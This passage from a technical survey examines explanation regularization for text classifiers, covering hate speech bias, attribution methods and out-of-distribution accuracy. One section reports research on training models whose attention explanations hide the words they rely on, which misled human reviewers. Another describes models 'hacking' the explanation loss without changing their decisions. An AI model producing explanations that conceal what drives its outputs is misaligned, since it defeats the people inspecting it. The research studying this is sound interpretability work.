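In this formula, *f* is the classifier's output, *x_i* is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real one. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers that represent it. Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 steps, which raised training time from one minute to thirty. With ten steps, training took six minutes.

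They trained a convolutional network, a simpler design than BERT, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of which were toxic. They used templates to create a test without the usual association between groups and abuse. "Being ___ is wonderful" is harmless and "I hate ___" is toxic, whichever group fills the gap. They compared ER with two alternatives: giving extra weight in training to comments that mention a group, and replacing every group name with the same placeholder.

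| Method | F1, all comments | AUC, comments naming a group | AUC, templates | False-positive gap, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.728 | 0.910 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight | 0.739 | 0.945 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.882 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| ER | 0.752 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive gap adds up how far the false-alarm rate for each group name is from the overall rate. A gap of zero means the false-alarm rate is the same for every name.

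ER nearly closes the gap and has the best score in every other column. The placeholder closes the gap because the classifier can no longer tell one group from another, but F1 on real comments drops sharply. In-distribution tests can mislead. For example, extra weight looks better than labels alone on the original comments but is worse on the templates, and the average attribution of "gay" rose from 0.272 to 0.353.

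ER may also have improved accuracy on ordinary comments, but this is less certain. Liu and Avci give 0.012 as the largest variance across five runs on the original data. If they mean the standard deviation, the F1 gain of 0.024 is probably not due to chance. If they do mean the variance, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.11, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

The template test also favours any method that ignores identity terms, because the label in a template always depends on the other words. In real abuse, the identity term is sometimes used as the insult, and Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier gives the term too little weight in those cases.

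They also tried the opposite guidance, pushing the attribution of listed toxic words towards 1. This clearly raised accuracy with 1% or 5% of the training comments (roughly 960 or 4,800). The advantage shrank with more data, as the ordinary classifier learned the toxic words without guidance. With very little data, both classifiers did worse than a simple rule that flagged every comment containing a listed word, so the list may be more useful as a rule than as guidance for training in that case.

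### From templates to news and other forums

Real writing is a more demanding test than artificial templates. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. To find the shortcut, they trained a simple linear classifier and picked 25 group terms from its most heavily weighted words. Ten of these also ranked highly for Stormfront.

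Their attribution method, called Sampling and Occlusion, measures how much the "hate" score falls when the program masks a word. A single measurement would depend on the particular words around it. A language model therefore proposes other words for the surrounding positions, and the method averages the fall over these variations:

*φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]*

Here *s* is the difference between the classifier's scores for "hate" and "not hate". The explanation loss is α times the sum of φ(*w*)² over the listed terms in the post, so α corresponds to λ. Because the averaging largely removes the effect of context, the loss penalises what "Muslim" contributes by itself. The classifier can still learn that the word matters in combination with others, as in a claim that Muslims are an infection, which it couldn't learn if the word were deleted.

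The main OOD test used 12,500 New York Times articles containing the listed terms. Kennedy and colleagues assumed that these contained no hate speech outside quotations, and counted every "hate" prediction as a false positive. For example, the ordinary classifier flagged the statement that for many Africans the most threatening ethnic hatred is "black against black". Kennedy and colleagues tested the Stormfront models on only the 5,000 articles with the ten terms. They also tested each model on the other forum. The table gives averages over ten runs.

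| Trained on | Method | F1, same forum | False positives, news | F1, other forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Labels alone | 67.9 | 22.2% | 42.8 |
| | Terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 39.1 |
| | ER, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 41.9 |
| | ER, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 39.2 |
| Stormfront | Labels alone | 55.4 | 7.7% | 53.8 |
| | Terms deleted | 54.6 | 7.5% | 55.3 |
| | ER, α = 0.1 | 55.6 | 6.1% | 55.8 |
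| | ER, α = 1 | 55.0 | 4.6% | 56.8 |

With the stronger penalty, false positives on news fall by more than half for the Gab model and by 40% for the Stormfront model. Welch's t-test, applied to the published means and standard deviations, gives *t* = 7.1 for Gab and 2.2 for Stormfront, both above the significance threshold of about 1.8. With the weaker penalty, only the Gab reduction is statistically significant.

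The strongly penalised model flagged fewer newspaper articles than the ordinary one, but it does not seem to have done so just by calling fewer texts hateful, which a test made up entirely of harmless articles would reward. On Gab itself, it flagged more posts than the ordinary model. It found slightly more of the hateful ones, 69.4% against 66.8%, but also raised more false alarms.

The figures give less support to Kennedy and colleagues' claim that their method maintains or improves accuracy on the same forum. The weaker penalty improves F1 on Gab by 1.6 points, but *t* is only 1.5. The stronger penalty helps far more on the news articles but scores 1.2 points below labels alone on Gab, so a developer would have to choose between the two penalties.

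The stronger penalty raises F1 by 3.0 points when the classifier is trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but the runs vary so much that the gain is not significant (*t* = 1.4). When the classifier is trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowers F1 by 3.6 points, which is a significant loss (*t* = 3.9).

The loss probably occurs because group names are useful evidence of hate on Stormfront. On a white supremacist forum, a post that mentions Jews is probably more likely to be hateful than one that does not, much as on Gab. The association fails only when the classifier is applied to newspaper text. Deleting the terms lowers the Gab model's score on Stormfront by almost as much, 3.7 points, which fits this explanation. Whether it is a mistake to rely on group names therefore depends partly on where people will use the classifier, at least if accuracy is the only concern.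 A separate objection is that flagging harmless posts because they mention a group is unfair, even if it raises the average score.

### When every other word counts as important

Joshi and colleagues include a similar experiment in an appendix to ER-Test. They also trained on Stormfront with a list of group terms, but they marked all the other words as important instead of leaving them free, and this change affected the results. The rationale for "I met a Muslim doctor" would be 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. They tested on Gab and on HatEval, a collection of tweets, using input×gradient attributions and three seeds. The bias gap in the table is their version of the false-positive gap that Liu and Avci used, so lower is better.

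| Criterion | Gab accuracy | Gab bias gap | HatEval accuracy | HatEval bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 89.4 | 1.09 | 63.7 | 1.64 |
| Absolute error | 88.1 | 1.43 | 63.3 | 1.80 |
| Squared error | 88.2 | 1.50 | 64.3 | 1.99 |
| Order loss | 92.8 | 0.59 | 64.5 | 0.92 |

Only order loss narrows the gap. Huber loss and cross-entropy widen it, as absolute and squared error do, and the same is true on Stormfront itself. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a more relaxed criterion is better for fairness. This may be because the rationale marks "I", "met" and "a" as strong evidence for the label, which they are not. Absolute error requires the model to match those marks, which is probably impossible, while order loss only requires the words to score higher than "Muslim". Kennedy and colleagues left such words unconstrained and got good results with a squared penalty, so the false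 marks may do more harm than the strictness of the formula.

Order loss improves accuracy on Gab by clearly more than the spread between seeds (*t* = 5.5), but this may not mean that the classifier got better at detecting hate. Only about 8% of the Gab posts that Kennedy and colleagues trained on are hateful. On a test set with that mix, a program that never predicted hate would be about 92% accurate, and its bias gap would be zero because it would produce no false positives for any group. A classifier could therefore improve on both measures just by predicting hate less often. Joshi and colleagues do not report how many hateful posts each model found, which would show whether this happened.

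### Marking the offending words

Human rationales give a hate speech classifier almost the opposite guidance to Kennedy and colleagues' method. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and two or three marked the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. On average, they marked between five and six words in a post of about 23. They often marked the group's name along with the insult. The three most common content words in the rationales for hateful posts are two slurs and "moslems", and "white" is among the most common in the rationales for offensive posts. Kennedy and colleagues would push the attribution of "white" towards zero, while training on HateXplain's rationales would often push attention towards it.

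Normal posts have no marked words, so Mathew and colleagues gave every word in them the same attention target. A group name in an abusive post should attract attention, but the same name in a normal post should attract no more than the words around it. This may train the classifier to use context, because it can't meet both kinds of target from the name alone.

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT and an older recurrent network with and without the rationales, using attention as the guided attribution and setting λ to 100. They measured bias with three AUCs for separating abusive from normal posts. They calculated each AUC for every targeted group, then combined the scores, giving most weight to the groups with the worst results. The first AUC covers only posts that mention the group. The second compares normal posts that mention the group with abusive posts that do not, and it is low when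 the classifier mistakes harmless mentions for abuse. The third compares abusive posts that mention the group with normal posts that do not, and it is low when the classifier misses abuse of the group.

| Model | Accuracy | Posts mentioning the group | Harmless mentions | Abusive mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels alone | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT, with rationales | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
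| Recurrent, labels alone | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| Recurrent, with rationales | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |

The accuracy gains amount to about 15 posts in a test set of roughly 1,920, which could be due to chance. The bias results for BERT are more encouraging. Mathew and colleagues state that rationales reduce bias on all the measures, but in their own results the recurrent network's score on harmless mentions worsened from 0.662 to 0.636. This measure is the closest to the mistake that Kennedy and colleagues set out to correct. The published results don't show how much scores vary across runs, so both the rise for BERT and the fall for the recurrent network are uncertain.

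It is also unclear whether the marked words caused BERT's improvement. After training, the words that received the most attention matched the annotators' choices less well than before, with F1 falling from 0.50 to 0.41. In the recurrent network, agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.51, as expected. If BERT's attention did not move towards the marked words, something else in the training must have reduced the bias. One possibility is the use of equal attention targets for normal posts, which make up about 40% of the labelled data. Spreading attention evenly requires no rationales, and entropy-based attention regularization encourages a similar spread for every text.

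All these scores are in-distribution, because the test posts come from the same collection as the training posts. Later studies also use HateXplain. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) trains a recurrent network with a modified attention mechanism and measures accuracy, bias and explanations on the same dataset. It therefore does not show whether the marked words help on posts from other sources. Herrewijnen and colleagues include HateXplain in their comparison of human rationales with random words.

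Doubtful labels limit what the dataset can show. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the rationales disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged the label problematic in 335 cases, or 17% of the whole test set. Some of the 335 were labelled normal but contained derogatory language about a group. The review probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because it covered only the disagreements and would have missed wrong labels that the classifier repeated. But if roughly one label in six is doubtful, a one-point difference in accuracy means very little.

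### Stance and named entities

Stance detection asks whether a text supports or opposes a given target, such as a policy or a politician. As in NLI, a fixed word list would be a poor substitute for annotation, since "freedom" might indicate support for one proposal and opposition to another. *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025) avoids the cost of annotators by having a large language model pick out the words, then ranks them by their relevance to each possible stance. The method uses no human rationales, so we cannot tell from its accuracy whether they help. Herrewijnen and colleagues test human rationales on stance data.

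Named entity recognition differs more from the other tasks because the model labels each word instead of the whole text. For instance, it must decide whether "Jordan" is a person or a place, and a useful rationale marks the words that indicate which, such as "flew to". Joshi and colleagues trained on Reuters news stories and tested on OntoNotes, which also includes telephone conversations and web pages. With absolute error, the score rose from 77.2 to 78.3 on the news stories and from 20.8 to 21.7 on OntoNotes. The OOD gain is small, but the runs varied very little, and Welch's formula gives *t* = 3.2, above the threshold of about 2.1. Cross-entropy lowered the scores to 64.5 and 17.3, and order loss also lowered both.

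The appendix reports these scores as accuracy, but an earlier workshop version by Joshi and colleagues reports the same figures as macro F1. Macro F1 is more plausible, because most words are not names and a model that labelled nothing would be far more than 21% accurate. Either way, the model performs poorly on OntoNotes. This may be partly because OntoNotes distinguishes eighteen kinds of entity and the Reuters data only four. A one-point gain on such a low score doesn't show that rationales make entity recognition work on new kinds of text.

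### Does it help to know the shortcut in advance?

The largest improvements come from experiments in which researchers knew the shortcut and specified it. Kennedy and colleagues removed 55% of the Gab model's false positives on news articles, and Liu and Avci almost eliminated unequal treatment on their templates. Ross and colleagues also saw a large improvement in their digit experiment, where the penalty covered the planted squares exactly. In NLI, where annotators marked the relevant words without knowing which cues a model might misuse, ER removed 3% to 4% of the errors.

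The comparison is partly unfair. Kennedy and colleagues chose the news articles because they contained the penalised words, so the test measured the one mistake that the training was meant to correct. The tests used by Stacey and colleagues cover every kind of error that an NLI model makes, including many that no rationale could prevent. A fairer comparison uses whole collections from other sources, where naming the group terms changed F1 by between −3.6 and +3.0 points, and only the loss was significant. The NLI gain of 0.9 points on MNLI is smaller than the 3.0-point gain, but it is consistent across both MNLI sets and comes from 25 runs.

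The benefit also depends on how much the ordinary classifier relies on the shortcut. On news articles, the Gab model started with 22% false positives and improved by 12 points, while the Stormfront model started with 8% and improved by 3. Before training with ER, a developer can check for this reliance by running the ordinary classifier on harmless texts that contain the suspected words. These texts don't need to be annotated individually if their source is reliable enough, and a list of 25 terms takes far less work to produce than explanations for half a million sentence pairs.

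But a word list works only for shortcuts that consist of particular words. HANS exposes NLI models that rely on how many words the two sentences share, and these can be any words, so a list cannot cover this shortcut. Human rationales do not identify it either, because people often mark the shared words.

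## Does the model come to rely on the words that people marked?

The accuracy results don't show which words a classifier used. Most studies that checked this looked only at the guided attribution, which training adjusts directly. Ferreira and colleagues compared six attribution methods on the same sentiment models. If a classifier has come to rely more on a marked word such as "dull", then methods that played no part in its training should also give that word a higher score. Under ordinary ER training they mostly didn't, and when the researchers forced the change, accuracy fell.

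### Following each word through the network

Three of the six methods are used for guidance: top-layer attention, attention rollout and input×gradient. The other three, ALTI and two versions of DecompX, are too slow for training but give a more complete account of how each word affects the output.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, designed ALTI to correct a weakness of rollout. Rollout treats an attention weight as an amount of information, but the network multiplies that weight by a vector, and a large weight on a tiny vector adds almost nothing. Within a layer, a token's new vector *y* is (apart from some constants) a sum of parts, one from each token. ALTI scores the part *T_j* from token *j* by how close it lies to the total:

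*c_j = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − T_j‖)*

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose "dull" contributes (2.5, 0.5) and "plot" contributes (0.5, 0.5), so the total is (3, 1), whose norm is 4. The contribution from "dull" is at distance 1 from the total, so its score is 4 − 1 = 3. The contribution from "plot" is at distance 3, so its score is 4 − 3 = 1. ALTI rescales the scores to sum to one, giving 0.75 and 0.25, and then multiplies the tables of scores across layers, as rollout does.

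That multiplication loses information, as Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, point out. Once a method has reduced each contribution to a single positive number, it cannot register that two contributions point in opposite directions and cancel. DecompX therefore keeps the vectors. It splits every token's vector into one part for each input word,

*x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)*

and passes all the parts through the layers separately. The difficult step is the feed-forward network inside each layer, which applies a curved function and so cannot simply process the parts one by one. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line through zero that gives the right answer for the total. If the function turns a total of 2 into 1.9, the line has a slope of 0.95, and parts of 3 and −1 become 2.85 and −0.95, which still add up to 1.9. ALTI leaves the feed-forward networks out.

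The second version of DecompX continues through the classification head, the final layer that produces the label scores. It gives each word a positive or negative contribution to a label. Ferreira and colleagues drop the sign, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted label also ranks as important.

They measure plausibility mainly by AUC, the percentage probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give about 50. If only "dull" is marked in "The plot is dull", word scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 give an AUC of 100. With scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, "dull" scores below two words and ties with the third, so the AUC is 17.

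### Attention moves, but the contributions stay the same

The next table gives the average AUC on SST development data over 15 runs, with the guided method in bold. "Joint training" means ordinary ER.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
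| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, input×gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Attention guidance raises the plausibility of top-layer attention from well below chance to 78.6. For DecompX with the classification head, which covers the whole path from input word to label, plausibility goes from 58.5 to 58.4. Two other plausibility measures, which focus on the highest-scoring words, also hardly change for DecompX. Anyone who inspected only the attention would conclude that the model had learned to use the marked words, but the other methods give almost no sign of it.

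ALTI is an exception, since its AUC rises by 5.5 points. Ferreira and colleagues call this a small effect, and it is small compared with the 43-point rise for attention, but applying Welch's formula to the published deviations gives *t* = 5.8, so it is not noise. ALTI is calculated partly from the top layer's attention weights, so some of the rise may simply reflect the change in attention. However, DecompX also uses those weights, and its AUC does not change.

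AUC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the words. If "dull" already had the highest score and its lead doubled, AUC would stay at 100. A classifier could therefore rely more on marked words that already ranked highest without changing its AUC. The researchers also compared models' full word rankings using a rank correlation, which likewise depends only on order. For every method except the guided one, an attention-guided model agreed with an unregularized model about as closely as two unregularized models agreed with each other.

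Attention can change a lot while contributions stay the same because the lower layers mix information from different words. Suppose that after these layers process "I hate this movie", the vectors at the positions of "hate" and "movie" have the same composition, 30% from the word "hate" and 70% from the word "movie". If top-layer attention is split between these two positions, attention to the "hate" position could rise from 20% to 90%, and the classification token would still get 70% of its information from the word "movie". Real networks mix words less completely, so the effect is weaker.

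The results for individual layers fit this account. With attention guidance, attributions became more plausible at the top layer but did not change in the layers below. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as "hacking" the explanation loss, meaning that training lowers the penalty without changing the features the model uses to decide.

### Deliberately misleading attention

An earlier experiment had shown that training can separate attention from reliance almost completely. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to pay little attention to words that the task required. They added a penalty of

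*−λ ln(1 − m)*

where *m* is the share of attention on the listed words. One task was to tell whether a Wikipedia biography described a man or a woman, with labels derived from the pronouns. BERT got about 73% right when the pronouns were hidden and 100% when it could see them. With the penalty, average attention on the pronouns fell from 81% to less than a thousandth of one percent, and accuracy was still 99.9%. The model must have been using the pronouns, because it could not have scored so highly without them.

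Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which this can happen. In a recurrent network, information about the pronouns passed to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When they set attention on the pronouns to zero after training, the network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model had no connections between words before its attention layer, and setting attention on the pronouns to zero cut its accuracy to about 50%. That model had made the pronouns' vectors larger, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a large vector still had an effect. Unlike raw attention, ALTI and DecompX take vector size into account.

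The manipulated attention also misled people. Three graduate students reviewed predictions from models that classified people as physicians or surgeons and depended partly on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when ordinary attention was highlighted, but none when the manipulated attention was highlighted.

The penalty in the deception experiment worked against the task. It discouraged attention to words the model needed, so the model could stay accurate only if information from those words reached its prediction another way. The explanation loss in ER rewards attention to words that are mostly useful, and the model is free to use them. The experiment therefore shows that a loss on attention can leave the model's reliance on words unchanged, but not that ER's loss does. The evidence that it does comes from the unchanged DecompX scores.

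Training a model to move its attention away from the words it needs can also lower its accuracy. When Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence to each SST snippet and penalised attention to the snippet, BERT stayed above 90% accuracy, but the recurrent network fell from 77% to 61%. They suggest that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to classify well while keeping attention off the snippet. If so, a larger encoder can more easily satisfy attention guidance without changing its decisions.

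### Why rollout and input×gradient hardly move

Rollout and input×gradient are global attributions, which leave less room for this kind of hacking. But under joint training their scores hardly changed, even when each was the guided method. Rollout rose from 27.9 to 28.7 and input×gradient from 50.7 to 53.8.

To check whether the target was unreachable, Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the explanation loss alone, ignoring the labels. This gives an estimate of how low the loss can go.

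| Guided method | Explanation loss alone | Joint training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Rollout | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Input×gradient | 0.349 | 0.432 | 0.358 |

A model trained only to match the rationales can match them closely under all three methods. Joint training lowers the attention loss most of the way to its minimum, but leaves the rollout loss at twice its minimum.

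Part of the reason is that the researchers chose the λ with the lowest label loss, which favours models that gave up little accuracy to match the rationales. A rollout loss of 0.064 is also small beside a typical label loss, so at λ = 1 there was little pressure to reduce it. But the size of the loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the attention loss is similar in size and changed readily, while the input×gradient loss is much larger and hardly changed.

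In a further experiment, the researchers gradually raised λ from 0 to 100. Even small values reduced the attention loss, but the rollout loss fell only at much larger ones. As the explanation loss fell, the label loss on SST development data rose, and it rose more steeply for rollout. They conclude that reducing one loss does not help reduce the other, which counts against the idea that rationales supply useful information about the task. However, a higher label loss does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If a model's confidence in a correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the label loss on that text rises from 0.01 to 0.22, but the answer is still correct.

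The results for the joint rollout models also weaken the usual explanation of ER's benefits. Their average scores were slightly higher than the unregularized model's on all four unseen datasets, but their attributions had hardly changed. The gains were too small to distinguish from chance. If they were real, greater reliance on the marked words probably did not cause them.

### Forcing the attributions to match

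To get models whose attributions did match the rationales, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a condition:

*minimise L_task subject to L_ER ≤ b*

The bound *b* is close to the lowest explanation loss a model can reach. Training still minimises a weighted sum, but the weight now rises while the explanation loss is above the bound and falls once it is below. For each model, the researchers kept the version with the lowest label loss among those whose explanation loss on development data was within 10% of the bound. None of the joint training runs reached that range.

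The next table shows the effect on plausibility, again as AUC on SST development data.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
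| Constrained, input×gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Attention guidance fails even here. Attention agrees with the rationales almost as well as it can, but both versions of DecompX are slightly lower than before. With rollout guidance, every method shows a large change, and attributions become more plausible in the lower layers too. DecompX without the head rises from 57.5 to 81.3. This is good evidence that these models use the marked words more, since a change confined to one layer or one formula would not appear in all six columns.

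The change carries over only partly to other texts. To measure this, the researchers marked five examples by hand, had a language model mark 50 short Yelp reviews in the same way, and corrected its output. On these reviews, rollout guidance raised the score for DecompX without the head from 60.3 to 67.9, about a third of the gain on SST.

If relying on marked words improves OOD accuracy, the rollout models should have done best on the unseen datasets. The next table gives macro F1 for the same models, ordered by average text length.

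| Test | Tokens per text | Labels alone | Constrained, attention | Constrained, rollout | Constrained, input×gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (ID) | 25 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Amazon | 107 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Yelp | 168 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
| IMDb | 288 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| Movies | 786 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

The models that rely most on marked words score below the unregularized model on every dataset. With rollout guidance, the drops on Amazon, Yelp and IMDb are far larger than chance would produce (*t* between 4 and 8), but the drop on Movies is not (*t* = 1.1). The attention models score about the same as the unregularized model, so the small average gains from joint attention guidance disappear when attention matches the rationales more closely.

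Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on marked words does not seem to be what improves OOD performance, and that relying on them too much reduces it. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. With rollout guidance, performance falls most on familiar data, by 3.3 points on SST compared with 1.5 to 2.5 on the unseen datasets, so the model has become worse at sentiment classification in general. This is roughly what one would see if training had removed some cues that work only in SST along with others that work everywhere. Zaidan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on only the marked phrases did badly, which shows that unmarked words also carry evidence, so a bound this tight would be expected to reduce accuracy.

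Input×gradient shows the opposite pattern, with much larger losses on unseen data than on SST. Greater reliance on marked words does not explain these losses well. As measured by DecompX, the input×gradient models rely on marked words far less than the rollout models do, but lose ten times as much on Movies. Their training was also unstable. Only about one run in three satisfied the bound and learned the task, so the researchers ran more seeds until they had 15 usable models. Among these, scores on Movies still had a standard deviation of 15 points, so some models must have done far worse than the average.

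With input×gradient, the longer a dataset's texts, the larger the loss, from 2.8 points at 25 tokens to 15.2 at 786. Subject does not explain the losses, since Movies and IMDb lose the most even though they contain film reviews, like the training data. On the 50 short Yelp reviews, the same models averaged 94.5, slightly above the unregularized model's 93.7, although they lost more than five points on Yelp as a whole. This is an interpretation of the published scores, not a finding of Ferreira and colleagues, and five datasets that differ in many ways cannot settle whether length is the cause. Still, the pattern suggests that a gradient penalty learned on 25-token snippets fails on long texts for a reason unrelated to how people justify a label. With rollout, the order is reversed, and the shortest texts lose the most.

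The experiment also leaves a large gap between its two conditions: DecompX scores hardly changed under joint training, while constrained training brought the explanation loss near its minimum. The only models in between are the constrained input×gradient models, whose score on DecompX without the head rose from 57.5 to 64.8. They did worse on all four unseen datasets, but their unstable training and trouble with long texts make it hard to attribute this to the added reliance. A looser bound on the rollout loss would be a cleaner test of a moderate increase. The experiment with λ from 0 to 100 included intermediate rollout losses, but its published results are losses on SST, not OOD scores. Ferreira and colleagues call for research into how much plausibility is desirable.

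They also used a single encoder and a single task, and argue that other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. The hate speech experiments give some reason to doubt this. Penalising the attribution given to group names more than halved false positives on news articles, so guidance can change decisions when it targets the right words and the attribution is hard to change superficially.

Select-predict pipelines offer another comparison, because their classifiers receive only the selected words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, built pipelines from BERT models trained on SST, with an attribution method rather than people choosing the words. The best pipeline scored 88.1 on Yelp from a tenth of the words, while BERT scored 87.9 from the full text. On IMDb the pipeline scored 81.8 against BERT's 84.3, and on SST 87.7 against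 90.1. Here too, restricting the classifier to the words that seem to matter improved OOD accuracy little or not at all.

### Does plausibility predict OOD accuracy?

Even if ER does not change reliance much on average, individual models with more plausible attributions might generalise better. A developer could then use plausibility to choose among models. Ferreira and colleagues compared each model's score on Movies with its accuracy on SST and with its plausibility on SST, as measured by DecompX with the classification head. They found no clear relation in either case, nor when they measured plausibility on the unseen data itself, for Movies and the 50 Yelp reviews.

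This is weak evidence that no relation exists. Across the unregularized runs, the standard deviation was only 1.6 points for DecompX plausibility on SST, compared with 4.4 for scores on Movies. A real relation would be hard to detect when models barely differ in plausibility and a few bad runs account for most of the differences in accuracy.

A larger test comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. The equivalent of a rationale is the image regions that a person, or the program that generated the question, marks as relevant. Ying, Hase and Bansal (*VISFIS*, 2022) trained about 100 models with different combinations of objectives. For the OOD test, they grouped questions by their opening words and divided each group 80 to 20 between the ID and OOD data, so that many question types common in one were rare in the other.

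They then measured how well each model's ID results predicted its OOD accuracy:

| Information from ID data | Correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.863 |
| Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| Accuracy and three tests of correct reasoning | 0.852 |
| Accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |

The three tests check whether the model is right when it sees only the relevant regions, unsure when it sees only irrelevant ones, and unaffected when irrelevant regions change. Neither the test results nor the quality of the explanations added anything to what accuracy already predicted. Only confidence did, and not for a second kind of model.

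Unlike Ferreira and colleagues, Ying and colleagues found that ID accuracy was a strong predictor. This is probably because Ying and colleagues' models had different training objectives and so differed more in quality. Ferreira and colleagues compared repeated runs of a few methods, which all scored about the same on SST.

Human guidance did improve OOD accuracy in their experiments. Their best method combined an ER-style loss with direct training on partly hidden images. On a dataset of computer-generated scenes, it raised OOD accuracy from 36.8% with ordinary training to 43.8%, and ID accuracy from 71.4% to 72.8%. With random regions in place of the relevant ones, OOD accuracy was 33.3%, so the annotations themselves mattered. But the method lowered average plausibility, measured by rank correlation with the human annotations, from 0.29 to 0.23. The loss that rewarded agreement with the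 annotations, used alone, raised both plausibility (to 0.37) and OOD accuracy (to 41.6%).

For single predictions, the plausibility of an explanation helped indicate whether the answer was correct, but only when the explanation was faithful. Ying and colleagues sorted about four million predictions by how faithful their explanations were (how well they described what the model did) and how plausible they were (how well they highlighted the right part of the picture). Among the most faithful explanations, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% of the time when it was as implausible as possible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to correctness.

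This pattern may not be causal, as they acknowledge. A question about one large, obvious object may be both easy to answer and easy to explain. Still, the pattern fits the results for attention guidance, which made attention far more plausible without making it describe the decision any better. It also implies that models could answer correctly because they use the relevant evidence, even if forcing their explanations to look right does not help.

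### Faithfulness on unfamiliar texts

All these comparisons depend on how faithful the attribution methods are. Ferreira and colleagues tested theirs by erasure, keeping or deleting the highest-scoring words and recording the change in confidence. ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best. They ran this test on the unregularized models and on SST, but not on the ER models or the unseen datasets. Erasure scores can also be misleading. In *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) greatly raised a model's scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts.

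Faithfulness is harder to measure on unfamiliar texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that attributions often scored higher for faithfulness on new datasets, although they had expected lower scores. Scores for randomly chosen words also rose, even though a random choice carries no information about how the model made its prediction. A model may lose confidence more easily on unfamiliar texts, whichever words are deleted. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend judging an attribution method by how far its score exceeds the score for randomly chosen words.

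For BERT trained on SST, input×gradient's margin over random words fell from 0.07 on SST to 0.04 on IMDb when the chosen words were deleted. The score for deleting its top words was nearly the same on both datasets (0.26 and 0.27), but the score for deleting random words rose from 0.19 to 0.23. On the opposite test, which keeps only the top words, input×gradient and random words both scored 0.31 on IMDb. Higher faithfulness scores also did not reliably mean more useful words, since only 4 of 36 correlations were significant when Chrysostomou and Aletras compared each method's scores with the accuracy of pipelines built from its words.

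ALTI and DecompX need too much memory or time for the full-length reviews in Movies, so Ferreira and colleagues had to use input×gradient to compare plausibility with accuracy there. If input×gradient is as weak on Movies as it was on IMDb, the comparison provides little evidence about whether models that used the marked words were more accurate.

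## Would random words work as well as human rationales?

Ferreira and colleagues compared attribution methods and found that ER sometimes raises scores on new data without making the classifier rely more on the marked words. The choice of marked words may therefore matter little. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with randomly chosen words in place of human rationales. On ordinary data, the random words worked about as well. Human rationales had a clear advantage only when the researchers added a strong shortcut to the training reviews.

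### The random-word control

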